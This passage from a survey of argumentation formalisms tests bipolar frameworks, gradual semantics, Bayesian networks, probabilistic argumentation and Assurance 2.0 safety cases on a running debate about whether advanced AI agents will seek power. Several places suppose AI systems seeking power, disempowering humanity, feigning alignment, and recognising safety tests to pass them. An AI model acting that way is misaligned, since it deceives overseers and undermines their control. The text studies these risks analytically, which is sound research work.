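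Deductive support instead carries attacks backward, from the supported claim to its supporter. An objection to the step to AI++ would also be an attack on the proportionality thesis, since anyone who accepted the thesis would have to accept the step. The two readings are duals, because a is necessary for b exactly when b deductively supports a. A program can handle both in one graph by reversing the arrows for one kind of support.

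Suppose that under the evidential reading every claim except the step to AI++ is prima facie. If the thesis is rejected, the step must then be rejected too, as under the necessary reading. The two readings give different results if we add a second supporter, such as the claim that AI+ systems could run in so many copies that they would find better designs by brute force.

| Reading of the support arrows | Step survives the brake with one supporter? | With two supporters? |
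|---|---|---|
| Deductive | yes | yes |
| Necessary | no | no |
| Evidential | no | yes |

The deductive answer in the first column is suspicious because the step has lost its only support and is accepted only because Dung's semantics accepts anything that no argument attacks. The necessary reading has the opposite fault. It makes every supporter another point of failure, so adding a good independent reason can only make the step more vulnerable. Evidential support gives a sensible answer in both cases, but someone has to decide which claims can stand without support, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about that.

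An unattacked prima facie argument can still be hard to believe. The grounded extension of the running example includes F, the prediction about liability law, only because nobody has attacked it. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* allows a reader who doubts F's premise to reject F without a counterargument, provided nothing else supports the premise. The reader can still accept the incentive argument. The drawback is that the framework then describes a range of reasonable positions instead of giving one answer.

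### Premises that work only together

Grace's basic case needs AI systems to be goal-directed, to have bad goals, and to be able to take control together. Three support arrows into the conclusion do not show whether it needs all three claims or just one. Abstract dialectical frameworks settle this by attaching a formula, called an acceptance condition, to each statement. Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues (2017), in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, define such a framework as a triple

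D = (S, L, C),

where S is a set of statements, L is a set of links between them, and C gives each statement its acceptance condition. The condition may mention only the statements that link directly to it.

Dung's graphs are a special case in which an argument with attackers c and d has the condition ¬c ∧ ¬d, so either attacker is enough to defeat it. If the condition is ¬c ∨ ¬d instead, c and d defeat the argument only together.

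For the basic case, let g stand for goal-directed systems, h for bad goals, p for the power to take control, and s for people stopping the systems in time. The same four arrows into "the future will be very bad" are compatible with different conditions:

| Acceptance condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g ∧ h ∧ p ∧ ¬s | all three reasons must hold, and people must fail to stop the systems |
| (g ∨ h ∨ p) ∧ ¬s | one reason is enough, unless people stop the systems |
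| (g ∧ h ∧ p) ∨ ¬s | the conclusion stands by default, and all three reasons together outweigh s |

The first condition is the closest to Grace's reconstruction. A critic who refutes h then defeats the conclusion without touching g or p.

To compute the grounded result, a program starts with every statement undefined. It makes a statement true if its condition would be true whether the undefined statements were true or false, in any combination, and false if its condition would be false in every combination. It repeats this until nothing changes. With the first condition, if h is undefined and the other reasons hold, the conclusion is undefined unless s is true. If h is false, the conclusion is false regardless of the other statements.

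The word "false" can mislead here, because the critic of h has given no reason to expect a good future. To distinguish withdrawing a claim from denying it, the analyst has to add a second statement, "the future will not be very bad", with its own condition. If both conditions fail, there is no presumption either way.

Circular support causes another difficulty. Suppose two forecasts of powerful AI each rely entirely on the other, so that each one's acceptance condition is the other. The conditions allow accepting both or rejecting both, and the grounded result leaves both undefined. Polberg (2014), in *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, calls support cycles the most controversial issue in frameworks with support, because each formalism treats them differently. Under evidential support, neither forecast is accepted unless one is prima facie, which seems right for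 forecasts that only cite each other.

*Weighted Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka, Pührer and colleagues, 2018) replaces true and false with degrees, which can be numbers between 0 and 1 or labels such as "accept", "borderline" and "reject". The analyst then has to specify how the conditions combine the degrees.

### Base scores and the DF-QuAD formulas

Quantitative bipolar frameworks use a single formula for all arguments in place of individual acceptance conditions. Such a framework is a quadruple

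Q = ⟨X, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩,

where X is a set of arguments, R⁻ contains the attacks, R⁺ contains the supports, and τ gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. A gradual semantics is a rule that turns these into a final strength σ(x) for each argument x.

One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed it to help people compare options in complicated decisions. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, later extended it to bipolar frameworks. The first step combines the attackers of x into one number and the supporters of x into another:

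v⁻ = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(y)), over all attackers y of x

v⁺ = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(z)), over all supporters z of x

An empty group counts as 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and no group can exceed 1. The second step adjusts the base score:

σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) · (v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺

σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · (v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ > v⁻

If x's attackers are stronger than its supporters, x loses a fraction of its base score, and that fraction equals the difference in strength. If the supporters are stronger, x's score rises from its base score by the same fraction of the gap between the base score and 1.

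For the running example, we make "advanced AI agents will seek power" the root of a tree. A supports the root and D attacks it, so A and D no longer need to attack each other. B attacks A, C attacks B, and E attacks D. Every base score is 0.5, and the calculation starts at the leaves.

| Argument | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| C and E | no attackers | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
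| A | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.375 |
| D | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Root | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.375 − 0.25) | 0.5625 |

If a strength above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the root is accepted. Without E, D keeps its full strength of 0.5 and the root falls to 0.4375, so it is not accepted. Both results are reasonable, although Dung's semantics leaves the second case undecided.

Adding F is less successful. F reduces C to 0.25, which raises B to 0.375 and lowers A to 0.3125. The root scores 0.53125, still above 0.5, although the liability law should have removed the presumption that agents will seek power. In a chain of arguments with base scores of 0.5, a change at the far end has very little effect on the root. Giving every argument except the root a base score of 1 reproduces Dung's all-or-nothing defeat on a tree like this one. The root then scores 1 with A to E, and 0.5 once F is added.

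Partial defeat does help with G, the comparison of six models. If F stays in the tree and G has a base score of 0.5, G halves E's score and raises D's to 0.375, which leaves the root at 0.46875. This result leans slightly against power-seeking and is easier to defend than the outright denial that Dung's graph produced.

### Restating an objection

Suppose someone adds a second objection to the original tree of A to E: "AI companies correct power-seeking whenever they find it, so it will not persist." This is D in other words, and E attacks it for the same reason. Each version has a strength of 0.25, and together they give

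v⁻ = 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375.

A's strength is still 0.375, so the root falls from 0.5625 to 0.46875, and repetition alone has reversed the verdict. In Dung's graph, the second version would make no difference because E would defeat both versions.

DF-QuAD combines attackers as if each were a separate reason. That is appropriate when a second objection brings new evidence, but the formula doesn't take the content of the objections into account. Entering the restatement as a supporter of D only partly fixes the problem. D's strength then rises to 0.375, which exactly balances A, and the root's strength is 0.5.

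Merging restatements before calculating strengths prevents double counting. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) merge arguments that several language models generate independently when their similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a model to give paraphrases similar base scores, but consistent scores do not prevent double counting if both paraphrases stay in the graph.

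Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to whether two objections rest on the same evidence, since objections with no vocabulary in common can depend on the same safety test and nearly identical sentences can cite different ones. ASPIC+ allows a better check because an analyst can use it to look for shared premises before assigning any scores.

### Rival formulas and their properties

Nico Potyka's quadratic energy model adds strengths instead of multiplying their complements. Let α be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and let

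h = α² / (1 + α²).

The final strength is τ(1 − h) if α is zero or negative, and τ + (1 − τ)h if α is positive. Small margins have very small effects because the formula squares them. In the tree of A to E, A has a final strength of about 0.431 and D has 0.4, so the root has a final strength of 0.5005.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, object that only the difference between the total strengths of attackers and supporters matters in this model. An argument with a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1 has a final strength of 0.2. Adding five more attackers and five supporters, all of strength 1, leaves it at 0.2, although seven attackers against five supporters is much closer than two against none.

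Their proposal also takes account of the size of the debate. If α⁺ and α⁻ are the sums for supporters and attackers, they replace α with

δ = α · |α| / (α⁺ + α⁻),

or with 0 if both sums are 0. A variant divides by the larger sum. Putting δ into the quadratic energy formula raises the argument with seven attackers and five supporters from 0.2 to 0.9. They also propose a new final step:

σ = ½ · (1 + clamp(2τ − 1 + γδ)).

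The clamp function cuts off values below −1 or above 1, and γ sets how much attackers and supporters count relative to the base score. With γ = 1, the three formulas give the root these strengths:

| Version of the tree | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.5625 | 0.5005 | 0.5125 |
| A to E, without E | 0.4375 | 0.4976 | 0.4911 |
| A to E, with D restated | 0.4688 | 0.4401 | 0.4911 |
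| A to E, with F added | 0.5313 | 0.5002 | 0.5035 |

For each version, all three formulas give a value on the same side of 0.5. None of them protects against the restatement of D, and under all three the conclusion still stands when F is added.

Researchers compare such formulas by general properties. Balance requires an argument's final strength to be above its base score when its supporters outweigh its attackers, and below it when its attackers outweigh its supporters. Monotonicity requires that extra attackers, fewer supporters or a lower base score never make an argument stronger. DF-QuAD, which Alfano and colleagues list as violating monotonicity, violates only a stricter version in which every extra attacker of non-zero strength must weaken the argument.

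DF-QuAD fails the stricter version because it saturates. Once one attacker has strength 1, v⁻ is 1 and further attackers don't change it. If one supporter also has strength 1, the two sides cancel and the argument keeps its base score, even against a hundred attackers of strength 1. This also violates balance if "outweigh" refers to the sums. Quadratic energy avoids this saturation. Under two other well-known formulas, the restricted Euler-based and multilayer-perceptron semantics, an argument with a base score of 1 stays at 1 whatever attacks it. For contested claims about AI, it is safer to keep base scores away from 0 and 1.

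### Cycles

A program computes every strength in one pass from the leaves if the graph has no cycles. If the graph has cycles, the program starts from the base scores and updates all the arguments repeatedly until the strengths settle, but they may never settle. Suppose A and D attack each other and both have a base score of 1. DF-QuAD reduces both strengths to 0 in the first round, restores them to 1 in the second, and alternates forever. Quadratic energy settles at about 0.68 for each. DF-QuAD also settles if both base scores are 0.5, giving each argument a strength of one third.

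Alfano and colleagues give a graph on which their proposal alternates between two values. They prove that a smoothed version converges if γ is small enough relative to the largest number of arrows entering any one argument. In tests with γ = 1 on graphs of 100 to 3,000 arguments, their formulas converged in at least 95% of cases. Lowering γ makes convergence easier to guarantee but limits how far any amount of evidence can move an argument from its base score.

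### What the strengths mean

The calculation does not justify reading 0.5625 as a 56% probability that advanced agents will seek power. A's strength of 0.375 measures how well the incentive argument holds up, and a poor argument can have a true conclusion. Bayesian networks and probabilistic argumentation do produce numbers that can be read as probabilities, but they require different inputs.

The choice of formula also affects the size of the result. Alfano and colleagues describe a small debate about AI and jobs in which the central claim has a strength of 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the restricted Euler-based formula. No observation about jobs could show which value is correct, because none of the formulas defines strength in terms of anything observable.

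The base scores are just as hard to justify. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives every speaker's argument a score of 0.2 because this produced reasonable results in early trials. Ng and colleagues have a language model choose among seven verbal labels, which a fixed table converts to numbers. Freedman and colleagues learn the scores from claims already labelled true, false or uncertain. That method has an external standard, but long-range forecasts about AI do not yet have true or false labels.

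One reply is that users should ignore the exact values and look only at rankings, or at how a strength responds to a change. Cunningham and colleagues partly do this with one measure, which records only whether a proposal stays on the same side of 0.5 when a summary replaces the full debate. They report that using other base scores made little difference to their interpretations.

The reply works for the direction of a single change, since removing E lowers the root under all three formulas. It works less well for comparing changes, which an analyst must do to decide which dispute to investigate first. Under DF-QuAD, removing E lowers the root more than restating D does. Under quadratic energy, restating D has a much larger effect than removing E, and under the 2026 proposal the two changes have the same effect. Changing the base scores can also reverse the order. If every argument except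 the root starts at 0.2, the root's strength under DF-QuAD is 0.504, and it falls to 0.484 if E is removed or to about 0.437 if D is restated.

Analysts can learn more by checking how far a base score could move before the verdict changed. With the other base scores at 0.5, the root stays above 0.5 under DF-QuAD as long as the base score of E, the worry about test-aware agents, is above 0.25. Under quadratic energy, E's score must be above 0.4. Both formulas therefore give a presumption of power-seeking to someone who rates that worry above 0.4, and neither does for a rating below 0.25. Between those values, the verdict depends on the formula.

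## Bayesian networks and probabilistic argumentation

Probability theory is the main alternative to argument graphs for keeping conclusions about AI risk open to revision. Power-seeking can be probable given that resources are useful, but improbable once we also learn that goals are bounded. New information can therefore overturn a conclusion without removing a premise, as in a nonmonotonic logic. Probabilities also have a testable meaning, unlike the strengths in gradual semantics. Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time.

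### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument about power-seeking AI into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true. The premises concern "APS systems", which make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion.

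| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
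| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

Under the weakest-link principle in ASPIC+, a chain of six premises at 80% each would be as strong as any one of them. Multiplying the probabilities gives only a 26% chance that all six hold, which a list of presumptions does not show.

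Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of premises can bias the result. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true, and so may treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. To check for this, he merged the six premises into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He doubts that this removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. The 5% is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

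Carlsmith's reasons for these figures include several arguments from the running example. For the third premise, he considers that training against observed power-seeking may help a lot (D), that a system may pretend to be better aligned than it is (E), and that liability may discourage companies from deploying doubtful systems, which is similar to F. For the fourth, he considers that the systems may have limited time horizons, which is close to B. He describes these considerations in prose, but his calculation contains only 40% and 65%. The May 2022 note is even less informative, because it doubles the total without identifying which premise changed or why.

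### MTAIR: from a chain to a network

Carlsmith's premises form a single line, but most disputes about AI risk branch. Whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects whether it will try to redesign itself, which affects how fast its abilities will grow. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to put such connections into one model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each disputed hypothesis is a node, and an arrow joins two nodes if learning about one would change the probability of the other, whether or not one causes the other. The arrows never form a cycle, so software can work through the graph from inputs to outcomes.

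A Bayesian network makes this idea exact. It consists of a directed graph without cycles and a table for each node, which gives the node's probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the relevant table entries:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later product of the project, the team entered Carlsmith's premises into modelling software along with estimates from the experts who had reviewed his report. The reviewers' median risk estimate was 9.15%, but their answers varied enormously. A few gave no usable answer because they were reluctant to accept the division into six premises, a kind of disagreement that no choice of numbers can express.

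The software also lets a user replace each probability with a spread of values. As the spreads around Carlsmith's figures widen, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the article explains that greater uncertainty does not actually make the world safer. An example with two premises shows why. Suppose the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, so the median is 0.09, but the mean is 0.25, the same as for two premises at exactly 0.5. Decisions should be based on the mean. If the model instead listed conditions that must all hold for humanity to be safe, wider spreads would raise the median risk.

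The mean changes when the estimates depend on each other. If the premises are either both at 0.9 or both at 0.1, with equal probability, the mean rises to 0.41. The article concedes that Carlsmith's premises probably have this kind of dependence and that its model leaves it out.

Some sceptics find no specific flaw in the argument but distrust it because abstract arguments with many steps often fail in unexpected ways. In Pollock's terms, this doubt is an undercutting defeater for the whole argument. In the MTAIR model, users enter a separate estimate of the risk based on such general considerations and choose how much weight it should have against Carlsmith's premises. The doubt can then affect the result, but only as a rival estimate, which a sceptic may not have.

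### AMTAIR: extracting networks automatically

Building these models by hand takes a long time. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents *AMTAIR*, a system designed to build them using language models. The system first extracts from a text the claims and which ones influence which, and writes them in ArgDown, a plain-text notation for argument maps. People can correct this structure before the system adds probabilities in an extended notation called BayesDown. An ordinary program then checks that the graph has no cycles and that the probabilities are consistent, and builds the network.

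In *Appendix M*, Meyer reports promising results for extracting argument structure and weaker results for extracting probabilities. On well-structured arguments, the system achieved an F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and invented links. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. The extracted probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases, and extraction was 50 to 100 times faster than doing it by hand.

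Errors of 0.15 in each probability can greatly change a long product. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by 0.15 would give a result of 0.8%, and raising them by 0.15 (with the last capped at 100%) would give 18%. Copying by hand can also introduce errors. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* attributes six probabilities to Carlsmith that differ from his. They multiply to about 6.4%, but the chapter reports 5%. A program could detect the faulty multiplication, but only a comparison with Carlsmith's report would reveal that the premises and numbers are wrong.

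### How an undercutter looks in a network

Argument B of the running example can be represented as a network of three nodes: whether resources help with almost any goal, whether an agent's goals are bounded, and whether the agent seeks power. Arrows run from the first two nodes to the third. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Do resources help with almost any goal? | Agent's goals | Probability that the agent seeks power |
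|---|---|---|
| yes | open-ended | 0.8 |
| yes | bounded | 0.2 |
| no | open-ended | 0.2 |
| no | bounded | 0.2 |

The second row shows B's effect. If the agent's goals are bounded, the usefulness of resources doesn't affect the probability of power-seeking, which returns to 0.2, the rate at which agents seek power for other reasons, such as their owners' orders. This pattern is the probabilistic counterpart of an undercut. If the second row contained 0.05 instead, bounded goals would be evidence against power-seeking, so B would also partly rebut A's conclusion.

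Suppose everyone agrees that resources are useful and that, because of commercial pressure, only 30% of agents will have bounded goals. The probability that an agent seeks power is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If the liability law raises the share with bounded goals to 80%, the probability that an agent seeks power falls to 0.32, while the premise about resources remains certain. The network also supports reasoning backward, which Dung's graph does not. Under the original assumptions, seeing an agent seek power should lower the probability that its goals are bounded from 30% to about 10%.

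Probabilities can also show which questions are worth investigating. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues asked experts for simplified networks of forecasting questions about AI risk. The resulting questions were nine times as informative as the usual ones on forecasting platforms.

The network cannot return "no view", which was the right verdict on the running example after the liability law. It gives power-seeking a probability of 32%, so it must give its absence a probability of 68%. These figures depend heavily on the background rate of 0.2, which someone had to supply.

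A Bayesian network can also fail to record why a number changed. Someone who ignores the liability law but comes to trust safety training could reduce the 0.8 in the first row to about 0.37, and would also arrive at 0.32. Comparing the old and new tables would show which number changed, but not who challenged it, on what grounds, or whether anyone had an answer. Adding nodes for commercial pressure and the law helps, but these represent the world rather than the debate about it. An analyst can attach notes about the debate, but the calculation doesn't use them.

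New kinds of objection take more work to handle, because the network can update only on exceptions that already have a node, such as bounded goals. If a critic thinks of another exception to A, the analyst must add a node, which doubles the size of the table for power-seeking, and fill in the new rows. Default logic has the same drawback.

### Two ways to put probability into an argument graph

Researchers have also added probabilities to Dung's graphs, which keeps the attacks visible. In the constellations approach, the uncertainty is about which arguments and attacks the graph contains. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) defines a probabilistic framework as a triple

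(A, R, P),

where A is a set of arguments, R is a set of attacks, and P is a probability distribution over the possible graphs made from them. The paper mostly uses a common simplification, in which each argument and attack has its own probability and is independent of the others.

Suppose that arguments A to D of the running example are certainly present, E is present with probability 0.8, and F with probability 0.3. There are four possible graphs, and grounded semantics gives a verdict on each:

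| Arguments present | Probability | Presumption about agents |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | they seek power |
| A to D | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | none |
| A to F | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | none |
| A to D, and F | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | they do not seek power |

The probability of having no presumption is therefore 0.38, a result that the three-node network could not represent. The 0.56 is the probability that the arguments that are present support a presumption of power-seeking, but agents might seek power even if no argument for it survives. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) recommends the approach for cases where one party does not know which arguments another is aware of. For instance, a regulator may not know whether a company has considered the liability law.

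The independence assumption is often unrealistic. For example, if F comes up only in discussions where E does too, the last row of the table has probability 0, and the probabilities of "they seek power" and "none" are both 0.5. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) describes work that avoids the assumption, including a framework that starts from a joint distribution over all the arguments. This framework requires someone to supply that distribution.

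In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed and the probabilities are degrees of belief in the arguments. A typical constraint is that if someone's belief in an attacker is above 0.5, their belief in its target must be at most 0.5. The approach suits G, the comparison of six models. G defeated E outright in Dung's graph, but here a reader impressed by G might only lower their belief in E from 0.8 to 0.5. The constraint then allows them to believe D but does not require it. They can also doubt F, although nobody has attacked it.

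*Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) applies the epistemic reading to structured arguments. *smProbLog* (2023) also uses this reading and provides a working program, but its probability distribution over parts of a logic program resembles the constellations approach's distribution over graphs. The epistemic and constellations approaches can therefore share methods of calculation even though their probabilities have different meanings.

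### Are the numbers invented?

Nobody has a record of past APS systems from which to calculate frequencies, so critics can fairly say that the inputs to all these models are invented. Carlsmith's own results support this criticism. They ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that one expert on AI risk may say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain. Engineers who attach confidence figures to safety cases face the same criticism.

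Carlsmith replies that numbers communicate his best guesses better than phrases such as "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. The reply also applies to argument graphs, whose verdicts depend on judgements about strength even when they contain no numbers. An analyst deciding whether to draw an arrow from F to C must judge whether the liability law is enough to defeat the argument from commercial pressure. Ranking D above A also requires a judgement about strength. Readers have more trouble finding and disputing these judgements when they aren't expressed as numbers.

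This shows that judgement is unavoidable, but not that anyone can judge probabilities to the nearest 5%. Ranking arguments requires less precision than assigning probabilities, because a person can be confident that the incentive argument is stronger than the training argument without knowing by how much. But many decisions depend on how probable an outcome is. A government would presumably spend much more to avert a 40% risk of catastrophe than a 1% risk.

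As with base scores, it helps to check how much a probability can change without changing the decision. With Carlsmith's other five estimates fixed, the total risk stays above 1% as long as the fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until humanity is disempowered, has a probability above about 8%. Someone who considers his 40% estimate for this premise invented may still have good reasons to think the probability is above or below 8%.

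## Deductive arguments with recorded defeaters: safety cases

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries have to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build them. Developers record every objection as a defeater, and the case is finished only when every step is deductive where possible and no defeater remains open.

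Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby know the work of Pollock, McCarthy and Dung but have decided they don't need it. Their reasons are the strongest argument against the formalisms described so far.

### The parts of a case

An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree with one claim at the top, such as "this coding model is safe to use in this company". An argument node joins each claim to the subclaims beneath it and contains a prose explanation of why they are enough to support it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the lowest claims. Many steps also need a side claim. If a developer argues that a model is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list, the conclusion follows only if the list is complete, so the developer has to state as a side claim that it is complete and support that claim separately.

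Safety engineers often accept argument steps in which the subclaims make the parent claim likely but not certain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) object in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that every such step contains an unstated doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive. To make the step deductive, the developer must write the doubt down, where others can attack it. A developer who can't yet identify the doubt can add an unsupported side claim that reads "something missing here".

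Bloomfield and Rushby call this policy natural language deductivism, a name Govier meant as a pejorative because she thought the approach misrepresented everyday argument. They adopt it with pride because they are concerned with safety cases instead. The premises need only be reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion is no more certain than they are. The deductive version of the power-seeking argument in the first section put all its uncertainty into one universal premise. A good safety case spreads the uncertainty over many small premises, each with its own justification, so a critic can say which one is wrong.

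Evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its negation. One popular measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)],

where c is the claim and e the evidence. Let c be "this model does not seek power" and e be "the model passed its safety tests". If a harmless model passes with probability 0.95 and a power-seeking one with probability 0.10, the measure is 0.81. But if power-seeking models recognise tests, as argument E of the running example suggests, they might pass with probability 0.90, and the measure drops to 0.03. A reader who was 95% sure beforehand that the model was harmless would still be about 95% sure afterwards, and could mistake that high figure for strong evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally, without numbers.

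### Why they do without argumentation theory

Nonmonotonic logics and argumentation frameworks compute what to believe when premises conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby don't need this, because they regard a case with an open defeater as unfinished and don't expect to draw conclusions from it. Until the case is finished, they want to know how much of it the defeater casts doubt on and how much a reply would repair. A finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that its authors are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the word "defeater" from Pollock and find argumentation theory's labels "in" and "out" useful, but see no direct application for the rest.

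This position is attractive where mistakes have serious consequences. A grounded extension contains the arguments that have survived the objections entered so far, and readers can easily assume those arguments are proven. An engineer, unlike a debater, can also respond to a good objection by changing the system. If a program weighs the objection against opposing arguments, the engineer may have an excuse to leave the system unchanged.

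### True, false and unsupported

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) assigns every claim one of three values, working up from the bottom of the tree. A defeater can be any statement that casts doubt on its target, and it is called exact if it states the target's negation.

| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Justified assumption | true |
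| Claim with nothing beneath it | unsupported |
| Claim reporting what the evidence is | true if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence shows | true, unsupported or false, if the evidence is strongly for it, neutral or strongly against it |
| Claim resting on subclaims and side claims | true if all of them are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an ordinary defeater | unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
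| Target of an exact defeater | true if the defeater is false, false if it is true, otherwise unsupported |

A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated. It has nothing beneath it, so it is unsupported. Under the sixth rule, its target is then unsupported too, however much evidence the target has, because nobody has yet shown the doubt to be unfounded. Every claim that depends on the target also becomes unsupported, up to the top of the tree.

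Confirming an ordinary defeater leaves its target unsupported rather than false, because the objection may only undercut the argument. The next step depends on the defeater's own value. If the defeater is unsupported, someone needs to investigate it, and if it is true, someone needs to change the argument or the system.

Falsity does not pass from a subclaim to its parent claim either. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because training removed its tendency to seek power, and tests then show that the training failed. The subclaim is false, but the model may still be safe because it is too weak to do harm. Inferring that it is unsafe would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of going from "if p, then q" to "if not p, then not q". The parent claim therefore becomes unsupported, not false. The value "unsupported" lets the developer withdraw a claim without denying it, which required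 a second statement in the abstract dialectical framework.

### The running example under these rules

Argument A's top claim is that advanced agents will seek power, and its subclaim is that more resources help with almost any goal. Suppose reviewers accept the subclaim and the step from it to the top claim. Then B, the argument about bounded goals, is a defeater attached to that step, and C, the argument about commercial pressure, is a defeater attached to B.

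| Arguments present | A in Dung's grounded semantics | A's conclusion in Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | accepted | true |
| A, B | rejected | unsupported |
| A, B, and C as an ordinary defeater | accepted | unsupported |
| A, B, and C as an established exact defeater | accepted | true |
| A, B, C, F | rejected | unsupported |

The two approaches differ in the third row. An ordinary defeater can only make its target unsupported, and an unsupported B still blocks A, so A does not recover even if everyone agrees that C is true. In Dung's theory, a successful attack on B is enough to restore A, whereas these rules require someone to show that B is false.

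C as worded does not show this, because the market could favour open-ended goals while many agents still had bounded ones. To be an exact defeater, C would have to claim that not many agents will have bounded goals, and derive this deductively from commercial pressure and side claims about how strongly markets shape the goals of AI systems. A critic would then use F, the liability law, to challenge those side claims. With either form of C, adding F makes A's conclusion unsupported again while the subclaim about resources remains true, as the first demand on a formalism requires.

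Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, a second defeater with a good subcase refutes the first only if the second is exact or if evidence contradicts the first, though they also write more loosely, without these conditions, that it refutes the first. A reviewer can work around the problem by manually marking B as "addressed", with an explanation, after which the tool treats B as a comment.

The strict rules treat G, the finding from a comparison of six models, more reasonably than Dung's graph, where G led to the conclusion that agents will not seek power. Here, G is an ordinary defeater of E. It leaves E unsupported, but an unsupported E still keeps D's reassurance from training unsupported.

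The drawback is that anyone can suspend any claim by attaching a doubt to it, so the whole burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim. If critics attach doubts to both "agents will seek power" and "agents will not seek power", each claim stays unsupported until someone refutes its defeater, accepts it as a risk or marks it as addressed.

These rules are also nonmonotonic, because adding a defeater turns a true claim into an unsupported one. Bloomfield and colleagues translate them into answer set programming. The two camps therefore agree that new information can remove a conclusion, but disagree about whether a program should choose the winning argument while objections are still open.

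### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation starts from the claim that a system is unsafe. Engineers list the reasons this might be true and try to refute each one. Looking for faults makes them less likely to notice only the evidence that the system is safe. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed his idea into a method for safety engineering. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, engineers have used the method successfully on real systems, including one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

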